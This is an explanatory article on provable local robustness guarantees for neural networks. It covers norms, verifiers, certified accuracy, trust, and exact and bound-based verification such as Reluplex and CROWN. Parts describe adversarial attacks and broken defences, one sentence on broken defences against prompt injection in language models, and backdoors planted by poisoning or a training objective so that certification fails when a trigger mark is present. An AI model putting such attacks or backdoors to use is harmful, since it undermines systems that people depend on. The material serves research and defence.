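# Provable local robustness guarantees for neural networks and their role in trust

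## What a local robustness guarantee says

A local robustness guarantee is a mathematical proof that a neural network gives the same output for every input close enough to a given one, under a stated definition of closeness. Interest in such proofs grew after 2013, when researchers found that imperceptible changes to a picture could make a highly accurate image-recognition network fail. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, list driver assistance, aircraft collision avoidance, reactor monitoring and medical devices among the safety-critical settings that neural networks are entering. A network that fails because of slight sensor noise should not be used in any of them.

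Whether such a proof is a good reason to trust a network is a separate and more disputed question. Much of the dispute depends on exactly what the proof establishes, and explaining that requires a few definitions.

### Scores, margins and layers

Most of the research concerns classifiers, which take an input x, a list of n numbers (for a grey-scale picture, the brightness of each pixel from 0 to 1), and compute a score for each of m classes. The list of scores is f(x), and the network's output, F(x), is the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of F(x) minus the highest score of any other class. If a network that reads handwritten digits gives "7" a score of 5.1 and the runner-up "1" a score of 3.8, the margin is 1.3. The output does not change as long as the margin stays above zero.

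A neural network computes its scores in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers z, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies an activation function to every result. The common choice is ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, so the layer computes max(0, Wz + b). For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and constant −0.5, inputs of 0.6 and 0.3 give 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4, which ReLU leaves unchanged, while inputs of 0.3 and 0.3 give −0.2, which ReLU turns into zero. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) describes the standard set-up, in which the last layer omits the ReLU and its results are the class scores. Training adjusts the weights, which number in the millions in large networks, and reading them doesn't show how the output will react to a small change in the input.

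### Adversarial examples

A small change to a picture can make a neural network misclassify it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported this in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it output a wrong class of their choosing, while keeping every pixel inside its legal range. An exact search is hard, so they used an optimisation routine that balances the size of the change against the network's error. It worked on every picture they tried, in all the networks they studied. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a set of randomly chosen pictures "ostrich" after an average change of about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

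Szegedy and colleagues used the term adversarial examples for inputs changed slightly to make a network misclassify them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the changes as small but intentionally worst-case. Random changes do much less damage, as Szegedy and colleagues found on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them still got the right label. Aimed changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The failures were not specific to one training run, since many of the same pictures also fooled networks with a different architecture, and some fooled networks trained on entirely different data, though far less reliably.

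Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as pockets in the input space that random sampling around an image will hardly ever hit. If that is right, correct labels on a thousand noisy copies of an image are only weak evidence that it has no adversarial examples nearby. Testing with deliberate attacks is better, but it only covers attacks that somebody has thought of. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes the history of the field as a cat-and-mouse game in which defenders propose safeguards and attackers respond with stronger methods. Only a guarantee that covers all the neighbours of an input can rule out attacks that nobody has invented yet.

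### The definition, and the distance inside it

A network F is locally robust at an input x, with radius ε (epsilon), if

for all x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ ε: F(x′) = F(x).

The definition covers every input within the radius. For a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, letting each pixel move up or down by one grey level, or stay the same, already allows up to 3 to the power 784 pictures, a number with 375 digits. That is too many to test one by one, so a proof, called a certificate, has to treat them together. This can be done by finding the lowest value the margin can reach anywhere within the radius. If that value is above zero, no picture in the set changes the output.

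Nothing in the definition fixes the distance. The researcher chooses it, usually from a family of measures called norms. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, set out the usual ones:

- The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number in the list.
- The l-2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add them up, take the square root.
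- The l-0 distance is the count of numbers that changed at all, however much (strictly a count and not a norm, but the name has stuck).

Suppose a picture has three pixels with brightness (0.2, 0.5, 0.9). Picture A darkens every pixel by 0.1, to (0.1, 0.4, 0.8). Its l-infinity distance from the original is 0.1, its l-2 distance is the square root of 0.03, about 0.17, and its l-0 distance is 3. Picture B darkens only the last pixel, by 0.3, to (0.2, 0.5, 0.6). Its l-infinity and l-2 distances are both 0.3, and its l-0 distance is 1. Picture A is closer to the original in l-infinity and l-2 distance, but B is closer in l-0 distance.

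The perturbation set is the set of inputs that count as similar to a given input, and the norm determines its shape. Around a three-pixel picture, an l-infinity radius gives a cube, an l-2 radius gives a solid sphere, and an l-0 radius of one gives three lines that cross at the picture.

The same network can therefore be robust under one distance and fragile under another. Suppose a toy classifier labels a three-pixel picture "light" if its pixels add up to more than 1.35, and "dark" otherwise. The original picture adds up to 1.6, so its margin is 0.25. Under l-infinity, the worst attack darkens all three pixels by ε and reduces the margin by 3ε, so the classifier is robust at every radius below about 0.083. Under l-2, the worst attack reduces the margin by ε times the square root of three, so the limit is about 0.144. Under l-0, an attacker allowed to change just one pixel can set the last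 one to zero, which lowers the sum to 0.7 and flips the label, so the classifier has no robustness guarantee for this picture.

Each of those short calculations is a real certificate that covers infinitely many pictures. They are easy because the score is a plain sum. With a few layers of ReLU between the pixels and the scores, one can no longer read off the worst change.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede that none of the three distances they use perfectly measures what people see as similar, and say they chose them largely because earlier work did. Some critics doubt that a ball defined by any such distance captures similarity, and a separate literature discusses this objection.

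### Verifiers and certified accuracy

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a radius and either produces a certificate or fails to. It is sound if it never certifies an input at which the network is not robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it certifies every input at which the network is robust. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a program that never issues a certificate is sound and one that always issues a certificate is complete. A verifier must be sound to be useful, since a certificate from an unsound verifier proves nothing. Completeness requires so much computation for large networks that researchers often do without it.

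When an incomplete verifier returns no certificate, either an adversarial example exists or the verifier's estimate of the worst case was too pessimistic, and the result does not show which. Li and colleagues distinguish deterministic verifiers, which never certify wrongly, from probabilistic ones, whose looser soundness allows a wrong certificate with a small stated probability, such as 0.1%.

A certificate concerns one input, so researchers describe a whole network by its certified accuracy at a given radius, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier also certifies. Mangal and colleagues call this verified robust accuracy. If the verifier is sound, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and robust. Testing with attacks gives an upper bound. Suppose a network classifies 970 of 1,000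 test pictures correctly, attacks break 200 of those, and a verifier certifies 600 of the other 770. The share that is both correct and robust is then between 60% and 77%, with 170 pictures undecided.

The share of pictures a verifier can certify can be far lower than a network's accuracy. Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST, identical except for the random seed that sets their starting weights, and ran a leading verifier on 100 test pictures for each. Average accuracy was 99.47%. The verifier certified an average of 81.6% of the pictures at an l-infinity radius of 0.006, 54.3% at 0.007, and 22.3% at 0.008. These figures include any certified pictures that the networks mislabeled, but with so few errors that can hardly matter. The verifier had five minutes per picture, so some pictures may have gone uncertified because time ran out, not because the network wasn't robust. The networks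 also differed widely, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points at radius 0.007, so the average doesn't describe any single network very well. Nobody could have predicted the low certification rates or the spread between networks from accuracy, which was almost the same for all ten.

### When certification happens

People use "certified" for rather different activities, and Mangal and colleagues usefully separate them by the stage at which they take place.

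In certified training, a developer builds a bound on the worst case into the objective, so that the network learns to be easy to certify as well as accurate. The method for computing the bound must be fast enough to run over thousands of batches of data and compatible with gradient-based learning. After training, a verifier still has to run on particular inputs to produce certificates.

After training and before release, a developer can run a verifier on a held-out test set to measure the network's certified accuracy. This estimates how well the network will perform on new inputs when an adversary can alter each one within the radius. It does not guarantee any individual prediction for a user.

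Once the network is in use, the verifier can check each input as it arrives. If it finds a certificate, the system returns the network's output. Otherwise, the system abstains, and a designer may have it reject the input or pass it to a person. Here the certificate applies to the individual prediction. It protects even when the input has already been tampered with, because if the original is within ε of the altered version, the network must give both the same label.

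The obstacle to checking inputs at run time is speed. Mangal and colleagues report that, for a small network, leading methods for certifying an already trained network could take up to five minutes per input to finish on up to 80% of inputs. Abstaining when the check fails also creates a new line of attack, because an attacker who cannot change the output may still be able to make the check fail, and a system that constantly abstains is useless.

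### What the guarantee leaves open

Local robustness means only that a network's output stays the same near a given input, so the output can still be wrong. A classifier that labels every picture "7" is useless, yet it is locally robust at every picture, at every radius and under every norm, and this is trivial to prove. For this reason, certified accuracy counts only inputs where the network is both provably robust and correct. On a test set with equal numbers of the ten digits, this classifier's certified accuracy would be 10%.

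The same problem arises in a less extreme form when a network misreads a 4 as a 9 by a wide margin. A verifier can correctly certify the network as robust at that input, and the certificate then establishes that every nearby image is misread too. Some definitions avoid this by requiring the correct class. Li and colleagues, for example, require the true class to have the highest score throughout the perturbation set. Checking this requires already knowing the true class, which nobody does for a live input.

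A certificate at one input also guarantees nothing about inputs outside its perturbation set. No useful network can have a certificate at every input. Izza and Marques-Silva prove this for any classifier on real-valued inputs that gives at least two different outputs. On a straight line between two inputs of different classes, the label must change somewhere, and every ball around that point, however small, contains both labels. In their example, a classifier with one input feature switches from class 0 to class 1 at about 0.6946. It is robust at an input of 0.7 for any radius below about 0.0054, but it is not robust at the switching point for any radius.

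A certificate claims that a network is robust at one input, while the proof rules out only robustness at all inputs. The proof therefore doesn't support the conclusion that certification is futile or that tools which declare networks robust are in error. For example, the toy classifier returns class 1 for every input within 0.005 of 0.7, whatever happens at 0.6946, which is outside that range. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, start from the same observation and draw a more useful lesson. They let the network abstain in a strip between the classes and require only that no two inputs within ε of each other get different labels, abstentions aside. They point out that a network that abstains on everything trivially meets this requirement.

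### Trust, and what it might rest on

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to connect a certificate, which is a piece of evidence, with a person's trust. It defines trusting a system as believing that the system will keep to a particular contract and accepting the risk that it may not. The trust is warranted if it is caused by the system's actual ability to keep the contract. The paper's example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a program's predictions because its interface looks polished. The program may be good, since firms with money tend to spend it on both, but the user would trust it just as much if the predictions got worse and the interface stayed the same. Such trust can still be right by luck, and *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise allows that trust can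 be appropriate without being warranted.

A certificate looks promising by this standard because its contract is explicit (a specific input, distance measure and radius), and a sound verifier will not issue one when the network violates that contract. But the contract is narrow, and a user may care about a different one. Jacovi and colleagues name two sources of warranted trust: reasoning that the user can follow and finds acceptable, and behaviour that holds up under a trustworthy evaluation. A proof does not fit neatly under either, because it concerns behaviour but covers the whole perturbation set rather than a sample of it.

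To follow a neural network's reasoning, researchers seek a mechanistic understanding of it, meaning an account of which internal parts compute what. They test the account by intervening on those parts. For example, if a group of neurons is supposed to detect the crossbar of a 7, switching the group off should change the output as the account predicts.

The literature contains four views of what trust in a network should rest on. Some researchers would base it on proven behaviour, because only a proof covers inputs that nobody has tried. Others would base it on an understood mechanism, because a network can behave well on every input anyone checks, but for bad reasons. A less demanding view is that tested reliability is enough, as it is for most of the medicines and machines people already depend on. A fourth view combines proof and understanding, using an account of the mechanism to make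 the proof feasible and the proof to show that the account is true.

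## The view that trust should rest on proven behaviour

Researchers who think trust should rest on proof point first to the record of failed defences. Since 2013, researchers have proposed many defences against adversarial examples, tested them against the attacks known at the time and reported success. Others have then broken those defences, several at a time.

### Defences that passed their tests

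In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten schemes for detecting adversarial examples. One scheme retrained a digit classifier with an eleventh class for adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner attacked the original network and showed the resulting pictures to the retrained one, which flagged 98.5% of them. When they aimed the same attack at the retrained network, it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than before (an average l-2 distance of 2.26, up from 2.05). Against an attacker who knew about the scheme, five of the ten gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

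A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, explained why so many defences had looked strong. The standard attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the network's error fastest. A defence that makes the gradient useless stops these attacks without removing the adversarial examples. For instance, a defence may clean each picture before classifying it, using a step with no usable gradient. The cleaned picture is nearly identical to the original, so an attacker can run the cleaning step as usual and compute the gradient as if the step weren't there.

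Athalye and colleagues examined nine uncertified defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers claimed that all nine could withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of the defences relied on making the network's gradients useless to the attacker. Athalye and colleagues' attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits each defence's designers had set for the attacker.

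Defences continued to fail even after their designers tested them more carefully. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around all thirteen defences they examined, although the designers had already tried adaptive attacks, meaning attacks built for the defence at hand. No single strategy worked on every defence, and the paper concludes that this kind of test cannot be automated. Defences for language models have failed too. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports fully or substantially breaking 12 well-known defences against prompts that make a model ignore its rules or obey planted instructions.

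The main defence that held up under testing was adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples generated along the way. Its best-known version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, when Athalye and colleagues attacked it at an l-infinity radius of 0.031, and they say their results do not invalidate its designers' claims. They also list warning signs of a useless gradient, such as random search finding adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. A defence with none of these signs is more likely to hold up than one with several, but the list covers only the faults that people had recognised by 2018, and a defender has to rule out every possible attack.

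### What a proof changes

A certificate covers every perturbation in a given set, so it holds however an attacker searches for one. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, asked whether certificates could end the arms race between attacks and defences. They trained a network with a single hidden layer on MNIST and proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise its test error above 35%.

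That is a poor error rate for MNIST, and certification usually reduces accuracy somewhat. But the 65% accuracy is a guaranteed lower bound, so no later attack within the radius can reduce it, whereas a better attack might reduce the 47% above.

Mangal and colleagues treat robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, so people can hold this view without believing that real attackers make only small changes. Mangal and colleagues also argue that a network that reacts to meaningless changes cannot be using the right concepts, but that is a separate argument about the reasons for the network's outputs.

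### A guarantee for a test set

Mangal and colleagues complain that the literature is often unclear about what one can conclude from a large number of certificates. They prove two theorems to clarify this. The first applies to a network whose developer runs a verifier on test data before release.

Write F\*(x) for the true label of x. An input x arrives from the usual source, and an attacker adds a change δ of size at most ε, chosen in any way at all. The theorem has two assumptions:

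- Any two natural inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart.
- The true label stays the same everywhere within ε of a natural input.

Under these assumptions, the network's accuracy on the altered inputs is at least its certified accuracy on the unaltered ones. The proof is short. Take an input that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier certifies. Then

F(x + δ) = F(x) = F\*(x) = F\*(x + δ).

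The first equality follows from the certificate, the second holds because the network was right about x, and the third follows from the second assumption. The network is therefore also right about the altered input, whatever δ was, and every such input counts towards accuracy under attack.

The second assumption also requires the classes to be separated, which isn't stated in that chain. If a 4 and a 9 were less than 2ε apart, the picture halfway between them would be within ε of both and would need both labels. Mangal and colleagues cite evidence that standard datasets are separated in this way. Where the assumption fails, an attacker can turn a 4 into a real 9 within the radius, and a certified network that still outputs "4" is then wrong.

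The theorem is about certified accuracy over all the inputs that could arrive, while a developer measures it on a sample. Mangal and colleagues point to Hoeffding's inequality as one way to connect the two. For n independently drawn test inputs, the chance that the measured share exceeds the true share by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this to 5% gives

t = √(ln 20 / 2n).

With 10,000 test inputs, t is √(2.996 / 20,000), or about 0.0122, which gives a margin of about 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. If a developer measures a certified accuracy of 60%, the true certified accuracy is at least 58.8% with that confidence, and by the theorem no attacker within the radius can push the network's expected accuracy below it. With only 100 test inputs, the margin is 12.2 points.

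All of this requires live inputs to come from the same source as the test inputs, apart from the attacker's changes. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) note in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* that this is hard to ensure in practice, and harder when an adversary is trying to prevent it. For example, a developer who certifies a sign reader on summer photographs has no bound for winter photographs.

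### A guarantee for a single answer

Mangal and colleagues' second theorem covers the run-time check, in which the system abstains on any input it cannot certify. If an input passes, the network gives it the same answer it would have given the unaltered original, because the original lies within the certified radius. This requires a sound verifier and an attacker who stays within the radius, but no assumption about how far apart the classes are or where the inputs come from.

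The answer need not be correct, since the network may have misclassified the original too. Mangal and colleagues state the result as "x is not an adversarial example", which is easy to misread. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict them in *Position*, where they write that a certificate gives no information about whether anyone has attacked the input. Both are right, because they assume different attackers. Suppose the verifier uses a radius of 0.1 and an attacker changes a picture of a 7 by 0.3, until the network classifies it and every picture within 0.1 of it as a 1. The altered picture then passes the check. Lorenz and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that a certified prediction shows that nobody manipulated the input. It shows only that no manipulation within the radius has changed the output.

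Cullen and colleagues worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" will drop their other protections, and they suggest that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. They also argue that certificates can help attackers, who can avoid searching within a published radius, and they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. These are good reasons to be careful about how certificates are described and shared, but they don't weaken either theorem.

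### Luck in training

Certified accuracy can depend heavily on chance. Le and Cao's ten MNIST networks differed only in their random seed, and their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. But the share of test pictures that the verifier could certify had a standard deviation of at least 20.5 points at every radius, and the best and worst networks differed by as much as 83 points.

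Le and Cao repeated the experiment with networks that tell whether a picture of the surface of Mars shows frost. The standard deviation was 11.8 points at the largest radius and between 4.9 and 6.3 at the others. The smaller figures are weak evidence of a seed effect, because testing each network on 100 pictures could produce a standard deviation of up to about 5 points even if all ten had the same underlying certified share. The MNIST spread is far too large to explain in this way.

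Le and Cao then surveyed eleven papers that reported gains in certified robustness of between 2 and 10 points, none with a confidence interval, and concluded that such gains are unconvincing. Their experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because they trained their networks in the ordinary way, whereas most of the eleven papers deal with networks designed or trained for certification. The spread among those networks could be much smaller, but nobody should assume so without checking, which would take only a few extra training runs for any given method.

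The spread matters less to someone deciding whether to trust a particular network, because a certificate applies only to the network that the verifier examined. A developer could even train ten networks and keep the best. Le and Cao object that this amounts to tuning the seed on the test data, so the top network may rank first because of the pictures in the test set. When they split their 100 pictures into halves, the networks' certified shares on the two halves had a correlation of at least 96.6% for MNIST but as little as 31.1% for Mars. The usual remedy is to choose the network on one set of pictures and measure it on a fresh one. The experiment shows that certified accuracy can't be assumed to carry over from one training run to the next, so a firm that retrains its network has to certify it again.

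### Forcing the network to abstain

In *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022) show that any defence that checks local robustness at run time is over-cautious, even with a complete verifier.

The toy classifier that calls a three-pixel picture "light" above a pixel sum of 1.35 shows why. For the picture with a sum of 1.6, the worst attack at an l-infinity radius of 0.05 lowers the sum by 0.15, to 1.45, so the picture passes the check. If an attacker makes exactly that change, the label "light" is still correct. But the verifier now has to check the area around the darkened picture, where a further drop of 0.15 would bring the sum to 1.30, below the threshold. The check fails and the system abstains, so the attacker has suppressed a correct answer without being able to change it.

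If a system can abstain, a picture must be robust at radius 2ε to guarantee an answer under an attack of radius ε. Certified accuracy at ε therefore overstates how often users of such a system will get a correct answer under attack, and the figure at 2ε is safer to quote. The difference can be large. In Le and Cao's MNIST experiment, raising the radius by only a third cut the average certified share by nearly three quarters.

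An attacker with access to the training process can do more damage. Lorenz and colleagues planted backdoors, hidden behaviours triggered by a chosen mark in the input. In one version, the attacker adds a term to the training objective that rewards failed certification whenever the mark is present, then sells the trained network. In the other, the attacker only slips marked pictures with random labels into somebody else's training data, equal to 1% of the total. The network can't learn a stable answer for marked pictures, so its margins on them become thin.

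With the first method, one MNIST network passed certification on 95.6% of ordinary test pictures at a radius of 0.04, almost exactly the rate of a clean network. Adding a small white square to the corner of the same pictures reduced the rate to 10.5%. A buyer who ran a verifier on ordinary test data would not have noticed the backdoor. Lorenz and colleagues also adapted existing backdoor defences, but these had little to no effect.

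With the second method, a network trained for certification at a radius of 0.05 still passed the check on 93.6% of marked pictures. It was one of five such networks, trained for different radii, whose accuracy on marked pictures averaged 8.8%. More than half of its certificates must therefore have gone to wrong answers, which is worse than abstaining. This does not contradict either theorem, because a white square is a much larger change than 0.05.

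The harm from forced abstention depends on what the system does next. Lorenz and colleagues calculate the average resources used per input as those used by the network plus a times those used by the fallback, where a is the share of inputs on which the system abstains. Suppose the network takes 5 milliseconds and a human reviewer takes 5 seconds. If the system abstains on 2% of inputs, the average time is 105 milliseconds. At 90% it is about 4.5 seconds, and the reviewers can no longer keep up. In their example, an app store scans submissions for malware and sends uncertified cases to staff. An attacker who hides the mark that triggers abstention in a widely used code library could block updates for everyone. A simpler automatic fallback would avoid the backlog, but would probably make more mistakes.

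### From a robust component to a safe system

People who rely on a car care whether it stops, and the network that reads the signs is one part of the car. A certificate for that network doesn't cover a planner that brakes too late. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that it is "relatively unexplored" whether a robust network makes the larger system safer, and that practitioners have not widely adopted certified defences.

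Mangal and colleagues draw on studies that tried to prove the safety of machines that navigate by camera. These studies found that a more accurate perception network can support a stronger guarantee for the whole system. In one of them, Calinescu and colleagues (2022) also found that networks trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on the inputs where they were locally robust. Mangal and colleagues infer that improving robustness could directly improve the system's safety.

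This inference is less well supported than either finding. A network can be more accurate on its robust inputs than on others without being more accurate overall, and making it more robust might even reduce its accuracy. The second finding better supports a modest use of certificates, in which the system relies more on a camera reading that passes the check and slows down or consults another sensor when a reading fails.

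### What standards and regulators ask for

Regulators have begun to ask for evidence of robustness, but the main texts do not require proof. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, comes closest to this view because it is devoted to using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

Aircraft collision-avoidance networks were an early test case for neural network verification. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a concept paper on machine learning. Under this guidance, which is not binding by itself, applicants should show that a trained model is stable and robust, and formal methods are one possible way to do so.

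Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate, but it does not require a formal proof or specify a perturbation radius. When the Act was still a proposal, Lorenz and colleagues described European guidelines and legislation as adopting the combination of a network, a verifier and a fallback. The adopted article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, but not a verifier.

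## Proving that a given network is robust

To certify a network that is already trained, a verifier must show that the margin stays above zero throughout the perturbation set. Some verifiers compute the lowest margin exactly. Others compute a lower bound, a number that the margin cannot fall below, which takes far less time but may be too low to prove robustness. The leading verifiers start with quick bounds and use more exact computation only where those fail.

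### A network small enough to check by hand

The network below has two inputs, x1 and x2. The perturbation set lets each of them vary between −1 and 1, which is an l-infinity ball of radius 1 around the input (0, 0). There are three neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h3 = ReLU(x1 + 1)

and the margin is

h1 + h2 − h3 + 1.5.

At (0, 0), h1 and h2 are 0 and h3 is 1, so the margin is 0.5. Since x1 + 1 is never negative in the set, h3 equals x1 + 1, and the margin simplifies to 0.5 plus the larger of |x1| and |x2|. Its lowest value in the set is therefore 0.5, so the network is robust at (0, 0). This algebraic shortcut isn't available for a network with thousands of neurons, but the example shows which methods find the proof and why others miss it.

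### Exact methods

A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. If we fix the state of every ReLU, the margin becomes a linear formula, and linear programming, a standard technique for minimising such formulas under linear constraints, finds its minimum quickly. But n ReLUs have up to 2^n combinations of states, which for 300 ReLUs is a number with 91 digits.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program of the same name that skips most of these combinations. The program extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programming. It searches for a counterexample, meaning an input in the perturbation set whose margin is zero or less. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as two separate variables and at first ignores the link between them. In the worked example, it might try x1 = 1, x2 = 0, h1 = h2 = 0 and h3 = 2, which gives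 a margin of −0.5. This is not a real counterexample, because x1 + x2 = 1, so h1 should be 1. Reluplex repairs the broken link and, if that violates another constraint, repairs that one next.

If Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into one case where that ReLU is active and another where it is inactive. The network is robust if every case ends in a contradiction. Reluplex also narrows the range of each variable as it runs, which often determines whether a ReLU is active without a split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs determined the states of all the others.

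In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues expressed local robustness as a query of this kind, a search for an input within the radius for which another class scores highest. This works for l-infinity distance and l-1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes to all the numbers) because linear constraints can describe both. An l-2 ball is round, so linear constraints can only approximate it.

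Mixed-integer programming gives the same exact answer using general-purpose solvers. It assigns each ReLU whose state is undecided a switch, d, which must be either 0 or 1. If the ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, four inequalities make its output h equal to ReLU(z):

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ z − l·(1 − d).

The inequalities force h to equal z when d is 1 and to equal zero when d is 0. The worked example needs switches for h1 and h2, each with l = −2 and u = 2, but none for h3, which is always active. The solver still has to search through the switch settings. Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi, a commercial solver, eight simple queries about aircraft networks, with four hours for each. Gurobi solved three in about a second and ran out of time on the other five, apparently because they required splitting into cases. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at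 most 93 seconds.

### Why no method is always fast

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

The reason is that ReLUs can encode logical clauses. The 3-SAT problem is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or not-b or c". If true is 1 and false is 0, the neuron ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds, so the sum of one such neuron per clause is the number of failed clauses. Two more neurons per variable can compute x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only when x is 0 or 1, and a large multiple of this penalises every value in between.

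The margin is the sum of the failures and the penalties, minus 0.5. Each input can range from 0 to 1, so the allowed inputs form an l-infinity ball of radius 0.5. The margin falls below zero somewhere in this ball exactly when some assignment satisfies all the clauses. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve 3-SAT fast, which most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do.

This result concerns the worst case, and many individual problems are still manageable. The annual competition for verifiers, VNN-COMP, includes 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four programs solved all of them, with about 100 seconds allowed for each.

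### The aircraft networks

Reluplex's main test was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system under development for unmanned aircraft. The system advises an aircraft to turn weakly or strongly left or right, or reports that it is clear of conflict. The original design looked up the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. An experimental version replaced the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), six hidden layers and 300 ReLUs. Earlier verifiers designed for neural networks had only handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

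Engineers had already tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues instead checked ten properties that cover whole regions of flight. Two of them require that a network never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks tested, in about 11 hours in total. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of 45 networks, at an average of 2.7 hours each, and ran out of time on the other four.

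Reluplex also found violations. When the vertical separation was large, one network was supposed either to continue advising "weak left" or to report "clear of conflict", but after 11 hours Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither. Another property failed on 35 networks, though the researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable, which shows that the usefulness of a proof or counterexample depends on the property being checked.

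Small neighbourhoods could also take hours to check. Katz and colleagues took five inputs to one aircraft network and tested whether any score could change by more than a set amount within a distance of 0.018, rather than whether the label could change. On one machine, the successful proofs took between 7 minutes and 10.6 hours. Testing every pair of nearby inputs in a region is even harder because the query contains two copies of the network. Reluplex could handle networks with several hundred neurons when checking around a single input, but only a few dozen when checking a whole region.

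The same ten properties are now a routine benchmark. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 combinations of network and property, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time, within the limit of 116 seconds per combination. Some of the improvement comes from graphics processors (GPUs), but much of it is from better ways of bounding the margin.

### Interval bounds

The simplest bound comes from interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper limit on every neuron's value, layer by layer. To get the lower limit, it multiplies positive weights by the lower limits of their inputs and negative weights by the upper limits, and it does the reverse to get the upper limit. This takes about as much work as running the network twice.

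In the worked example, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2. The third neuron, h3, also lies between 0 and 2. The lowest margin these limits allow is

0 + 0 − 2 + 1.5 = −0.5,

so the proof fails, even though the true minimum is +0.5.

The bound allows h1 and h2 to be 0 while h3 is 2. But h3 is 2 only when x1 is 1, and then h1 and h2 always add up to 2. Interval arithmetic discards the fact that all three neurons depend on x1. In a deep network, this happens at each layer, so the intervals can become uselessly wide, although developers can train networks to keep them narrow.

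### Straight lines in place of ReLUs

A better bound keeps track of the inputs. CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, places each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z ranges from l to u, its output is never above the line that rises from 0 at z = l to u at z = u:

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The ReLU's output is also never below the line αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1. With α = 0, this line matches the flat part of the ReLU, and with α = 1 it matches the rising part.

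CROWN then works backwards from the margin. It substitutes the lower line for each neuron with a positive weight and the upper line for each neuron with a negative weight. This gives a lower bound in terms of the previous layer, and CROWN repeats the step until only the inputs remain. The substitutions require the bounds l and u for every neuron, so CROWN first computes them by applying the same procedure to each neuron as if it were the output.

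In the example, h3 is exactly x1 + 1. Using the same slope α for h1 and h2 gives

margin ≥ α(x1 + x2) + α(x1 − x2) − (x1 + 1) + 1.5 = (2α − 1)x1 + 0.5.

The x2 terms cancel, which cannot happen once intervals replace the variables. For x1 between −1 and 1, the minimum of this expression is 0.5 − |2α − 1|.

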